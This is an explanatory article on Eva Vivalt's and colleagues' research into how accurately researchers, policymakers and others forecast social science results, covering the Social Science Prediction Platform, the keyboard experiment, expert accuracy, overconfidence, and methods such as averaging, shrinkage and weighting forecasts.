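# Eva Vivalt's research on how accurately people forecast research results

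## What does it mean to forecast a research result, and why collect such forecasts?

Eva Vivalt is an economist at the University of Toronto who studies obstacles to basing policy on evidence. She is a principal investigator on three trials of guaranteed income, according to VoxDev's profile *Eva Vivalt*. She and Stefano DellaVigna of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP), a website where researchers post a study and collect forecasts of its results before anyone knows them.

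Vivalt became interested in forecasts partly because past studies are a poor guide to new results. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk from the platform's early days, she said that anyone who uses a database of earlier evaluations to predict the effect of the next one should expect to miss by more than 100 percent of that effect. Programmes work differently in different places, and there are rarely even five studies of the same programme, far too few for a statistical model to explain the differences. People who know the setting may have some of the missing information, so Vivalt wanted to record their predictions and check them against the results.

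### An invented study and two forecasters

Suppose researchers want to know whether after-school tutoring helps pupils. They recruit 2,000 pupils and randomly choose half to get a year of tutoring, while the rest carry on as before. This is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), a study that assigns people to an intervention or a comparison group by chance. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike in every way except the tutoring, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference between them at the end of the year to the tutoring.

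If tutored pupils average 61 points on a maths test and a comparison group averages 60, the treatment effect is one point. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with not receiving it. One point means little to a reader who doesn't know the test, so researchers often divide the effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome usually varies between people. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect is 0.10 standard deviation units (SD). If tutored pupils also attend school two more days a year, and attendance has a standard deviation of 20 days, that effect is 0.10 SD too, which puts both effects on the same scale. For comparison, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, cite an average effect of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development programmes.

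Before the results came in, two people made forecasts. Ann predicted 0.30 SD for both outcomes. Ben predicted 0.10 SD for test scores and 0.50 SD for attendance. The absolute error of a forecast is its distance from the reported result, whatever the direction, so Ann missed by 0.20 SD twice, while Ben was exactly right once and then missed by 0.40 SD. Their mean absolute errors are the same:

Ann: (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20

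Ben: (0 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.20

Mean squared error (MSE) separates them. It is the average of the squared distances:

Ann: (0.20² + 0.20²) / 2 = 0.04

Ben: (0² + 0.40²) / 2 = 0.08

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than two moderate ones, and on this measure Ben did twice as badly as Ann. Which measure is better depends on whether an occasional wild forecast does more harm than moderate errors every time.

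Both measures compare the forecast with the reported result, which is only an estimate of the true effect. With 1,000 pupils in each group, a measured effect of 0.10 SD is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Someone who forecast 0.15 SD would be recorded as wrong by 0.05 SD, though that difference might be due entirely to chance in which pupils were sampled.

### The argument in *Science*

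DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, a short article in the journal *Science*, argued that researchers should routinely collect forecasts like Ann's and Ben's. (Devin Pope is an economist at the University of Chicago.) They noted that scientists judge a new finding by how far it departs from what the field believed, but that hardly anyone had recorded those beliefs.

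Forecasts need to be collected before the results are known because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to feel that they would have predicted it. A dated forecast records what they expected beforehand, so they can't revise it later. DellaVigna told Counts (2019), in *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*, that researchers who present new findings regularly hear from the audience that everybody knew this already, and that in most cases somebody would have said the same about the opposite results. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* retells a trick that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld played on his readers in a 1949 review of a huge study of American soldiers in the Second World War. He reported that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from the cities, and gave the obvious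 reason that they were more used to hardship, before admitting that the researchers had found the opposite.

Recorded forecasts can also show that a null result is informative. A null result is one that researchers cannot distinguish from no effect. Journals are less likely to publish such results even when the methods were sound. This is a form of publication bias, in which a study's findings influence whether it is published. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed comparing the result with the average expert forecast rather than with zero, as the usual test does. If the tutoring trial had found an effect of 0.02 SD, with a margin of error running from -0.07 to 0.11, the usual test would find no clear effect because that range includes zero. But if experts had forecast 0.30 SD on average, the trial would provide new information by showing that they had overestimated the effect of tutoring.

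Forecasts make a null result more interesting only if people expected an effect. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, David McKenzie and Edward Miguel, both advisers to the platform, point out that a null result is more interesting, and perhaps easier to publish, when people were fairly sure the programme would work than when everyone foresaw the null. In an interview for Hear This Idea, *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021), Vivalt said that a very surprising result is a great contribution if it is correct, but is also more likely to come from an error or from something peculiar about the setting. An editor who used forecasts only to pick out surprises would therefore publish more mistakes.

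The article's remaining argument is that forecasts can help researchers choose what to test. In its example, a team is helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but only enough people to test three. If its members had recorded their forecasts for several years, they could give more weight to colleagues with good records and drop the ideas that looked hopeless. Alternatively, they could test the ideas where a trial would teach them most. *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (Vivalt, 2019) illustrates the difference with a choice among ten interventions. People are already confident about how some of them will perform, so a study would change few minds. Others are uncertain but unlikely to turn out best. A trial is useful if it could change the decision, and forecasts collected beforehand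 help identify such trials.

Not all of these reasons for collecting forecasts require the forecasts to be accurate. Even a badly wrong forecast records what somebody believed, and a null result can contradict that belief. But using forecasts to choose among interventions makes sense only if the forecasts contain real information about the effects.

### The keyboard experiment

In 2019 the best evidence that they do came from an experiment that DellaVigna and Pope ran in 2015 and reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), which Vivalt did not co-write. They recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had them press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Everyone received $1, and each a-b pair scored a point. One paragraph of the instructions varied across 18 versions, or treatments, with about 550 workers on each.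 Some workers earned a bonus for their points, others earned money for a charity, and others read a comparison with how their peers had done.

Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope wrote to 314 academics, mostly with some connection to behavioural economics. They showed the academics the average score under three simple pay schemes (no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points, 10 cents per 100 points) and asked them to forecast the average score in the other 15 treatments. Of the academics, 208 gave a complete set of forecasts. So did 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

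Five of the academics, drawn at random, would receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. Someone whose forecasts were all off by 100 points would lose $50, and someone whose forecasts were all off by 200 points would lose $200. Under this rule, people do best by stating the average score they expect. DellaVigna and Pope decided against prizes for the top five forecasters, which might have tempted people to gamble on extreme answers.

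As a group, the experts forecast well. Across the 15 treatments, the correlation between their average forecast and the actual score was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relation. The average forecast missed by about 94 points, or 5 percent of the typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and 96 percent of them were less accurate than the group's average forecast. This effect is known as the "wisdom of crowds". About 37 percent of the experts beat the group's average on any single treatment, but they were mostly different people each time. Over 15 treatments, almost everyone made some large errors, which averaging reduced. Small groups got most of this benefit. The average of five experts missed by 114 points and the average of twenty by 99.

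Picking the right expert was harder than adding a few more. Professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and neither a high citation count nor a publication on a treatment's topic was associated with greater accuracy. The experts had wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse. A forecaster's accuracy on one treatment predicted accuracy on the rest much better than these credentials did, especially outside the academic group. DellaVigna and Pope used such measures to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15 percent on forecasts not used in the selection.

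Whether the academics beat the non-experts depends on the measure. The academics had lower absolute error and mean squared error, and the online workers had the highest. But when DellaVigna and Pope compared only how well people ranked the treatments, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers did as well as the academics. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the academics' average. Many online workers had guessed too low for every treatment, and a forecaster who is 300 points too low on each one has a large absolute error but still ranks them perfectly. A manager who only wants the most effective of 15 options needs only the ranking, but someone deciding whether the best option is worth its cost also needs to know how large its effect is.

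These findings come from 15 treatments in a single artificial task, and the forecasters had three of the results to guide them. DellaVigna and Pope thought that experts might have more of an edge in a field such as health insurance, where knowledge of the institutions matters, or if they spent more than a few minutes on their answers. Settling this would take forecasts on many unrelated studies, with some of the same people answering repeatedly.

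### How the prediction platform works

A single research team cannot easily gather such data. In a post on her website when the SSPP opened, Vivalt described the obstacle as a coordination problem. Every team wants as many forecasts as it can get, but experts ignore more requests as they receive more. A central site can spread requests among experts and track the same forecasters across studies. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt launched a trial version in 2019, and the full site opened in July 2020. Bogdanoski and Hoeberling, in *Announcing the launch of the Social Science Prediction Platform*, listed three opening projects, including a trial of ways to discourage dangerous irregular migration from the Gambia.

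Researchers at universities and other institutions can post studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform for free. They can limit responses to people they name, or accept them from anyone with an account or anyone with the link, so respondents may be professors, students, officials or members of the public. Respondents make their forecasts independently. The platform's *FAQ* contrasts this with a prediction market, where people see one another's estimates before giving their own and may rely on them.

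The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends a survey of 10 to 15 minutes. Forecasters first read a page or two about whom the study covers, how many people take part, what the intervention is and how the researchers assign it. They then read how the researchers measure the outcome, and enter a forecast by typing a number or moving a slider. The forecast can be in standard deviations or in natural units such as percentage points. A pilot run before the launch found that forecasts were larger when the slider was wider. By default, the survey ends by asking forecasters how confident they are and whether they have done research on the topic or in the setting. The study team marks one or more questions as key and commits to reporting the results for those. It should collect the forecasts before it knows the results, or at least fix the questions by then, since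 a team that has seen its data might ask only about the oddest findings.

At first, the team struggled to get enough people to answer. The platform offered graduate students a $25 gift card for completing ten surveys, and by the middle of 2021 it had 19 projects and a little over 1,600 predictions, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters*. In 2023 the team began paying a standing group, which it called the Superforecaster Panel. The name was misleading, because graduate students, faculty and other researchers could apply without any record of accuracy. Members could earn a total of $1,000 for answering surveys regularly. More than 90 people joined, and each new survey then received over 60 predictions.

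A second panel, called the Forecasting Panel, followed in 2025. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, panellists must complete 80 percent of the surveys posted in each half-year, roughly 15 to 25 projects, and receive $200 each time they do. Those who stay for the full year and finish in the more accurate half get another $300. Most of the money rewards completing surveys, which encourages panellists to forecast dull studies as well as interesting ones.

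The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks people on its public *Top Forecasters* page by mean absolute error in SD, the measure on which Ann and Ben tied. The page includes only people with at least ten numeric forecasts across five or more studies with known results, so that one lucky guess cannot put anyone on top. A second score, relative error, compares forecasters with others who answered the same questions, which is fairer to those who happened to take on hard studies. A negative relative error means better than average.

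Nobody can score a forecast until the study's results are reported. The first 100 projects, posted between 2020 and 2024, drew 53,298 forecasts, but only 66 of the projects had results available when DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed them in *Forecasting Social Science*. They found that the forecasts were too optimistic on average but still informative.

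## How accurate are the forecasts, and do experts do better?

The 100 projects contained 1,482 key questions, according to the thread in which Vivalt (2025) announced the paper. That is about 15 questions per project and 36 forecasts per question. The Social Science Prediction Platform reported in a newsletter that more than 4,700 people took part. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, which invited people to predict their findings, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) counted about 34,000 forecasts on projects with results and another 19,000 that could not yet be scored.

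Those 34,000 forecasts cover only 66 projects, so they provide limited evidence about how optimistic people are in general. For example, if heavy rain keeps people away from a training programme and the trial finds a small effect, nearly every forecast for that trial will be too high, and the hundredth will add little information to the first few. The data are better suited to comparing forecasters, because people with different backgrounds answered the same questions.

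### How forecasts can be too high and still informative

Although forecasters expected too much on average, DellaVigna and Vivalt describe the average forecast as "quite predictive" of the actual effect. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a group of forecasters considers four school programmes:

| Programme | Average forecast (SD) | Result (SD) | Absolute error (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
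| Text reminders | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Teacher training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| School meals | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Tutoring | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every forecast is too high. The forecasts average 0.25 SD and the results average 0.10 SD. But the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.90, and the only ranking error is that school meals come ahead of teacher training. A school with money for one programme would correctly choose tutoring based on the forecasts, but if it weighed the cost against the forecast benefit, it would expect twice the effect it got.

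The forecasters' mean absolute error is 0.15 SD. Someone who predicted zero for all four programmes would miss by only 0.10 SD on average. Someone who knew that effects in education tend to be around 0.10 SD, and predicted that for all four, would miss by 0.05 SD. A forecaster can therefore have a low absolute error just by knowing how large effects usually are, without knowing anything about the particular programmes, including which was best.

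Vivalt's earlier research with Aidan Coville, an economist at the World Bank, offers a partial explanation for why people expect too much. They surveyed 400 people, many of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops for policymakers, policy practitioners and researchers. Participants guessed the effects of various programmes, saw results from academic studies, and then gave new estimates. In *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, slides from a World Bank talk, Vivalt (2025) describes two biases in how participants revised their views. They revised them more when results were better than expected than when results were worse, which she calls asymmetric optimism. They also gave too much weight to imprecise results and too little to precise ones, which she calls variance neglect.

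Together, the two biases would lead policymakers to overestimate a programme's impact by 10 percent. They would believe that an effect of 0.10 SD was 0.11 SD, so these biases alone cannot explain a large overestimate. Publication bias probably contributes too. A forecaster who has mainly read published studies has seen too few with disappointing results, and would overestimate impacts even after weighing every study correctly.

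### Academics and specialists

Academics were more accurate than non-academics. DellaVigna and Vivalt described the academics' accuracy as "slightly higher" in the abstract of the first version, from November 2025, but dropped "slightly" in the April 2026 revision. In both versions, they report that expertise in a study's field did not increase accuracy. A labour economist, for example, would forecast the tutoring trial about as well as a specialist in schooling.

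One possible reason is that academics in any field have read many trial results and know that most effects are small. As the table showed, that knowledge alone can greatly reduce a forecaster's error, and specialists have no more of it than other researchers. Vivalt and Coville's survey fits this explanation, since Vivalt reports that the policymakers started out expecting larger effects than others did and were more certain of their views. If the non-academics on the SSPP start from similar beliefs, their forecasts will be further off when the effects turn out small. But they are a varied group, and only some are policymakers.

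Specialists who relied on earlier studies of a programme would gain little from them, because past studies are a poor guide to a new result. This is why Vivalt became interested in forecasts. In the same slides, Vivalt considers someone who predicts a new study's effect from the average effect in past studies of the same intervention and outcome. This person would get the direction of the effect right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The typical error, measured by the square root of the MSE, was 2.5 times the average effect for the median combination of intervention and outcome. For example, if past tutoring trials had found an average effect of 0.10 SD, an error of 0.25 SD in predicting the next one would be normal.

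Expertise might also do harm if it makes people slow to accept bad news. *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial* tested this. According to the abstract, quoted in *Follow the science?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the researchers asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast a field trial's compliance rate (roughly the share of people who would do what the trial assigned them to do) and its treatment effect. The researchers randomly varied which question came first, since thinking about compliance first might have reminded forecasters that a programme can't do much for people who don't take it up. They also told some forecasters, chosen at random, that a pilot of the experiment had produced null results.

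The forecasters were far too optimistic whichever question came first, and those who knew about the failed pilot hardly differed from those who didn't. People who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to the news that the treatment was ineffective.

Forecasters were randomly assigned to hear about the pilot, so the comparison is a fair test of how people react to such news. The experts were not clearly wrong to react so little. Pilots are usually small, and small studies often miss real effects, so an expert who has seen this several times has good reason to discount a pilot that finds no effect. But here the trial's result matched the pilot's, and the forecasters were too optimistic, so discounting the pilot made them less accurate. One trial is not enough to tell whether experts who discount pilots are usually right.

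### Practice, pay and the forecasting panel

Vivalt wrote that the SSPP's paid panellists, who take most of the surveys on the platform, forecast very accurately compared with other users. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that repeat forecasters in general had no such advantage, so practice alone may not explain the panel's accuracy.

It is hard to improve with practice on the platform because forecasters may wait years for a trial's result. Someone who has answered 20 surveys but seen only three results has had little chance to notice that their guesses are always too high.

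The panel differed from other repeat forecasters in several ways. The Social Science Prediction Platform paid panel members to answer regularly, which may have made them read the study descriptions more carefully. They had also applied to join, so they were probably already keener than the average user. And the platform recruited academic researchers for the first panel, so some of the panel's advantage over other users may come from academics' greater accuracy. To test whether the money matters, the platform could accept more applicants than it can afford to pay and choose at random which of them to pay.

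### Why the confident did worse

People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt noted that this differs from most of the literature, and that she and DellaVigna could investigate it because the platform follows the same people across studies. They found that overconfident individuals accounted for the pattern, and a summary DellaVigna (2025) reposted attributed it to "a subset of persistently overconfident forecasters". He also reposted a comment calling it the Dunning-Kruger effect in practice, referring to the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance.

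To see why tracking individuals helps, suppose Cara and Dev each forecast the results of two studies and rate their confidence out of 10. Cara rates hers at 9 and 8, and misses by 0.28 and 0.32 SD. Dev rates his at 5 and 3, and misses by 0.08 and 0.12 SD. Each was more accurate on the study they felt surer about. But someone who saw only the four answers, without names, would conclude that confidence makes forecasts worse, since the two most confident answers had the largest errors. That pattern appears only because Cara is both more confident and less accurate than Dev.

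DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding is about differences between people like Cara and people like Dev, so it doesn't imply that people should trust their own forecasts less when they feel sure of them. But if a research team knows nothing else about its forecasters, high confidence is a bad reason to give an answer extra weight, because the most confident answers may come mostly from people like Cara.

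Vivalt and Coville measured overconfidence differently. After participants had seen the evidence, they compared the range in which each participant was 95 percent sure the true effect lay with the range that person would have reached by combining their earlier beliefs with the evidence according to the rules of probability. Vivalt reports that the participants' ranges were 31 percent narrower. If the correct range ran from 0 to 0.20 SD, for example, the typical participant's would run from about 0.03 to 0.17 SD. Policymakers, practitioners and researchers all seemed to share this bias, so research experience apparently didn't protect against it.

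### Forecasters who are accurate again and again

Someone who forecasts one study almost perfectly may just have been lucky. DellaVigna and Vivalt found a substantial correlation in accuracy across studies, so people who did well on some studies tended to do well on others. Luck would not produce this correlation, because if 1,000 equally skilled people forecast ten studies, the 100 who did best on the first five would be only average on the last five. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group whose accuracy persisted, whom they call superforecasters. These are not the same people as the members of the 2023 "Superforecaster Panel".

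Some accurate forecasters may understand why one programme works and another doesn't, while others may simply give small forecasts every time. In the table above, the person who answered 0.10 SD to everything had a third of the group's error, and would remain accurate as long as most effects stayed small. Both kinds of forecaster are useful to a researcher who needs a realistic effect size. But a charity choosing between tutoring and school meals needs a forecaster who understands why programmes differ, because one who always gives the same small forecast can't help it choose. To distinguish the two, researchers could check whether a forecaster ranks interventions correctly, as well as how far each forecast misses.

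In July 2025, before releasing the paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt posted a ten-minute survey on the SSPP asking people to predict its results, including the average forecasts and how accurate forecasters were. The first version of the paper compares the findings with those expert forecasts. When Vivalt announced the paper that November, she described some of the results as surprising.

### Who counts as a non-expert?

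The size of the academics' advantage depends on the comparison group. Non-academics on the SSPP have found a website about social science experiments, read a page or two about a study and entered a forecast. Many work in policy or have a degree in a related subject. Unlike most of the public, they are not laypeople, meaning forecasters with no research training. If these users already know more about research than the public does, academics will outperform them by less than they would outperform the public.

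DellaVigna and Pope's keyboard experiment shows how much the choice matters, because several groups forecast the same 15 treatments. The blog Slate Star Codex lists their average errors:

| Group | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Academics | 169 |
| PhD students | 171 |
| Undergraduates | 187 |
| MBA students | 198 |
| Online workers | 271 |
| Random guessing | 416 |

The academics' error was about 10 percent lower than the undergraduates' and 38 percent lower than the online workers', so the size of the expert advantage depended on which non-experts the academics were compared with. The gap between undergraduates and online workers was 84 points, far larger than the 18-point gap between undergraduates and academics.

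DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about field expertise comes from comparing specialists with other forecasters on the same platform, many of whom are also researchers. Economists could therefore beat the public by a wide margin even if an economist who studies schools does no better on a schools trial than one who studies taxes. On this reading, general research training helps a great deal, and further specialisation adds little.

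Differences in pay and effort complicate all such comparisons. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) gave experts and laypeople the same task. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and in some versions they can pay to punish those who contribute little. Forecasters saw the design of 20 such experiments and how well groups did without punishment, then predicted how well groups would do with it. The experts came from the SSPP and the laypeople from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

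Both groups knew that the researchers would judge their predictions by squared error, but only the laypeople were paid. Each received $2 and could earn up to $10 more for accuracy. If money makes people try harder, this difference would make the experts' advantage look smaller than it is. Both groups spent just under half a minute on a typical prediction, which is some reassurance that neither rushed.

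### The missing results and the people who chose to answer

The 34 projects without results could change the estimate of how optimistic forecasters are. Some may just need more time, since a team that posted a three-year trial in 2024 could not have had results by the end of 2025. Leaving out such trials does not bias the estimate if they resemble the others. But if teams with disappointing results take longer to write them up, or never do, forecasters would look more accurate than they are, because the missing trials would be the ones whose results they had greatly overestimated.

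Suppose forecasters overestimated effects by an average of 0.10 SD in the 66 finished projects and 0.20 SD in the other 34. The average across all 100 would be 0.134 SD, a third higher than in the finished projects alone. The overall average could instead be lower if the missing results turned out unusually good, but publication bias usually works in the other direction. The teams commit to reporting the results for their key questions, which reduces the problem, but the SSPP can't make them finish a study.

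The projects are not a random sample of social science either. Teams post them voluntarily, some because a journal or funder suggested it. The Social Science Prediction Platform announced that the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post studies it has accepted based on their design, before outcome data are available. Two American foundations, Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan, invite the researchers they fund to create surveys on the platform. Studies posted this way have already passed a review, and their descriptions may be clearer and easier to forecast from than those of an ordinary study.

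Forecasters choose whether to join and which surveys to answer. An expert on cash transfers may answer only surveys on that topic, while a student may pick whichever surveys look easy. The difference between their average errors would then partly reflect which studies they chose, so a fair comparison has to look at people who answered the same question. Even that comparison can't show how accurate the experts who ignored the invitation would have been. The people who answer most often also have the most influence on the totals. By mid-2026, the platform's home page showed 76,313 predictions on 150 studies, but only 442 active forecasters.

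## Can better questions and averaging improve the forecasts?

Before the Social Science Prediction Platform opened, DellaVigna and colleagues tested whether a survey's layout changes people's forecasts. Their pilot ran from 18 December 2019 to 9 January 2020, according to its public registration. In it, 106 people, including academics, PhD students and staff at research organisations, made 772 forecasts of the results of three field trials. The *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted all three based on their designs. In Mozambique, community workers visited vulnerable households, and researchers measured HIV testing. In Rwanda, teachers of a compulsory entrepreneurship course received training. In Burkina Faso, poor households received cash, with or without other help.

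Everyone read a description of a trial and saw the average and standard deviation (SD) of each outcome. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly varied four features of the survey. Just before forecasting, people saw an example that mentioned an effect of either 0.1 or 0.3 SD, which might have influenced their answers. They forecast either in SD or in raw units, such as the percentage of households with someone tested. They either typed a number or moved a slider, which ran from -0.5 to 0.5 SD or from -1 to 1 SD.

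| Feature | One version | Average forecast (SD) | Other version | Average forecast (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the example | 0.1 SD | 0.16 | 0.3 SD | 0.17 |
| Units | Raw units | 0.16 | SD | 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typing | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Range of the slider | -0.5 to 0.5 SD | 0.12 | -1 to 1 SD | 0.21 |

Only the slider's range clearly affected the forecasts. The wide slider raised the average forecast by 0.09 SD, which is most of the size of a typical effect in development research. Forecasts of every size were higher on the wide slider, and only one person moved the narrow slider to its 0.5 SD maximum, so the difference didn't arise simply because the narrow slider cut off high answers. People may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were plausible, or started from the middle and moved a certain distance along the bar.

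The other three differences were 0.01 SD, but with about 50 people in each group, the pilot could have missed a shift of up to about 0.05 SD. Typing avoided the hint but produced more extreme answers. Typed forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.25 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for slider forecasts.

The pilot could not show which version made forecasts more accurate, because none of the three trials had released results. It measured only whether the answers changed. If effects are usually smaller than people expect, a narrow slider will tend to bring forecasts closer to the results. A slider that stopped at 0.2 SD would do this even better, but the researchers would then be supplying much of the forecast themselves. It makes sense to use the same range for every study, since forecasters could otherwise seem more optimistic about one than another just because its slider was wider.

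### Why averaging works

For any group of forecasts, the following is always true:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose three people forecast effects of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 SD, and the true effect is 0.10 SD. Their average forecast is 0.15 SD.

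Average squared error of the individuals: (0.20² + 0² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.0142

Squared error of the average forecast: (0.15 - 0.10)² = 0.0025

Variance of the forecasts: (0.15² + 0.05² + 0.10²) / 3 = 0.0117

The last two numbers add up to the first. Averaging removes the 0.0117 because the guesses of 0.30 SD and 0.05 SD missed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. That number is a variance, which can't be negative, so the average forecast's squared error can never be larger than the individuals' average squared error. The best individual can still be more accurate than the average forecast, as the second person was here by being exactly right, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be.

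The equation also shows that averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same forecast. If all three people had forecast 0.15 SD, the variance would be zero and the average would be exactly as wrong as each forecast. With only three forecasters, some of the error in the average may be random error that a fourth forecast would have cancelled. In a very large crowd, nearly all the random error cancels, leaving the bias that the forecasters share.

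The experts in the keyboard experiment shared little bias, which is why their average forecast beat 96 percent of them. Other groups have shared more bias. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were noisy and biased, and did no better than simple rules such as assuming that behavioural interventions have no effect. Averaging predictions from more behavioural scientists would have reduced the noise but not the bias.

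### How many forecasters are enough?

DellaVigna and colleagues concluded from the pilot that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects, because the average forecast was already very precise. For HIV testing, 73 people gave an average forecast of 0.23 SD, with a margin of error of 0.04 SD either way. Individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18 SD, so the margin would have been about 0.09 SD with 15 people and about 0.06 SD with 30. People disagreed much more about test scores in Rwanda, where 15 forecasters would have left a margin of 0.17 SD, so a team that expects disagreement should aim for 30 or more.

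These margins describe how close a small group's average is likely to be to the average of a much larger group. They contain no information about how close either is to the truth. To see the difference, suppose individual forecasts vary as much as they did for HIV testing, and everyone shares a bias of 0.10 SD. The expected squared error of the average is then 0.10² + 0.18² / *k*, where *k* is the number of forecasters. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss:

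| Forecasters | Squared error from individual differences | Squared error from shared bias | Typical miss (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0324 | 0.0100 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.0022 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| 79 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |

Averaging five people's forecasts removes most of the error that averaging can remove, much as in the keyboard experiment. Going from 15 people to 79 hardly helps. If the team could instead cut the shared bias to 0.05 SD, the average of 15 forecasts would typically miss by about 0.07 SD. Adding more people without reducing the bias could not achieve that. Most projects on the platform already have more than enough forecasts by this standard. In February 2025, McKenzie and Miguel reported on a World Bank blog that the median completed project had 79.

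Economists who predict growth and inflation face the same limit. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied how the accuracy of an average changes as it includes more of these professional forecasters, using a model in which any two forecasters' errors are equally correlated. If that correlation is *ρ*, the error variance of the average of *k* forecasters is [*ρ* + (1 - *ρ*) / *k*] times that of one forecaster. When *ρ* is 0.5, averaging five forecasters cuts the variance by 40 percent, and no number of forecasters can cut it by more than 50 percent. People who read the same studies and make the same mistakes have highly correlated errors, so a team gains more from recruiting forecasters who think differently than from recruiting more who think alike.

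### Shrinking forecasts that are too high

Shared bias is easier to correct when it usually runs in the same direction, as it does on the platform, where forecasters tend to overestimate effects. In the revised version of their paper on the first 100 projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore not only average the forecasts but also shrink them and give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate.

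Shrinkage means moving a forecast towards a more typical value. A simple formula for it is:

corrected forecast = benchmark + *s* × (original forecast - benchmark)

The benchmark is the typical value, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1. If *s* is 1, the forecast is unchanged, and if *s* is 0, the benchmark replaces it. When Vivalt announced the first version of the paper, she advised funders, policymakers and researchers to collect forecasts but to shrink the effect sizes "by about 1/2". This corresponds to a benchmark of zero and an *s* of 0.5.

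Halving the forecasts would work well in the earlier invented example of four school programmes, where the group forecast 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 SD and the results were 0.02, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.20 SD. The halved forecasts are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 SD, which reduces the mean absolute error from 0.15 to 0.025 SD. Someone who answers 0.10 SD for every programme has a mean error of 0.05 SD. Once halving has removed most of the exaggeration, the group beats that person because its forecasts distinguish better programmes from worse ones.

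The choice of benchmark affects the error. Moving the same forecasts halfway towards 0.10 SD, instead of halfway towards zero, would leave an error of 0.075 SD. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends shrinking towards "realistic benchmarks", and what is realistic depends on the kind of study, so a text-message reminder should have a different benchmark from a large cash grant.

Researchers can estimate *s* from past studies by plotting results against forecasts and drawing the best-fitting line. Its slope shows how much the result tends to rise when the forecast rises by one unit. For the four school programmes it is 0.52, close to the half that Vivalt advised. Different forecasters need different amounts of shrinkage. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports slopes between 0.86 and 0.90 for three recent AI models, so their forecasts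 would need little shrinkage.

How much a team should shrink its forecasts also depends on how it collects them. In the pilot, halving the average forecast would give 0.06 SD for the group with the narrow slider and about 0.10 SD for the group with the wide one. Both groups were forecasting the same trials, and the sliders were randomly assigned, so at least one of these corrections must be wrong. A team that borrows a shrinkage factor from the platform's past projects should ask for forecasts the same way those projects did.

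Halving every forecast leaves their order unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. Shrinkage also can't correct a forecast that is wrong about the direction of an effect. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) give the example of a study in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets in many countries and recorded how often people returned them. Economists predicted that people would return 69 percent of wallets with no money and 66 percent of wallets containing $94. The actual rates were 39 and 66 percent. The economists expected the money to lower returns by 3 percentage points, but it raised them by 27. Halving their forecast would give a fall of 1.5 points, which is still in the wrong direction and barely closer to the actual result.

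### Giving accurate forecasters more weight

A simple average gives every forecaster equal weight. Since the same people tend to forecast well across studies, a team might get a more accurate average by giving their forecasts more weight. One common rule makes each person's weight proportional to 1 divided by their past mean squared error (MSE), so someone with half the MSE of another person gets twice the weight.

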